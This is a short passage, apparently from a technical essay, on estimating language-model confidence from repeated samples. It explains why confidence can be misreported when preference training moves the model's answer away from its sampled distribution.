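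Users would still have to generate several samples whenever they want the uncertainty. The two behaviors also share the same parameters, so training on one kind of prompt can change behavior on others. Jin and colleagues, for example, found that training on mathematics lowered entropy elsewhere. The more serious weakness is that the samples may reflect a different belief from the one behind the answer. If preference training leads the model to answer B while it still samples A 70% of the time and B 30%, the relevant confidence is 30%, the share of samples that agree with B. A system that reported the share of the most common sampled answer would report 70% confidence in B, which is wrong 70% of the time.
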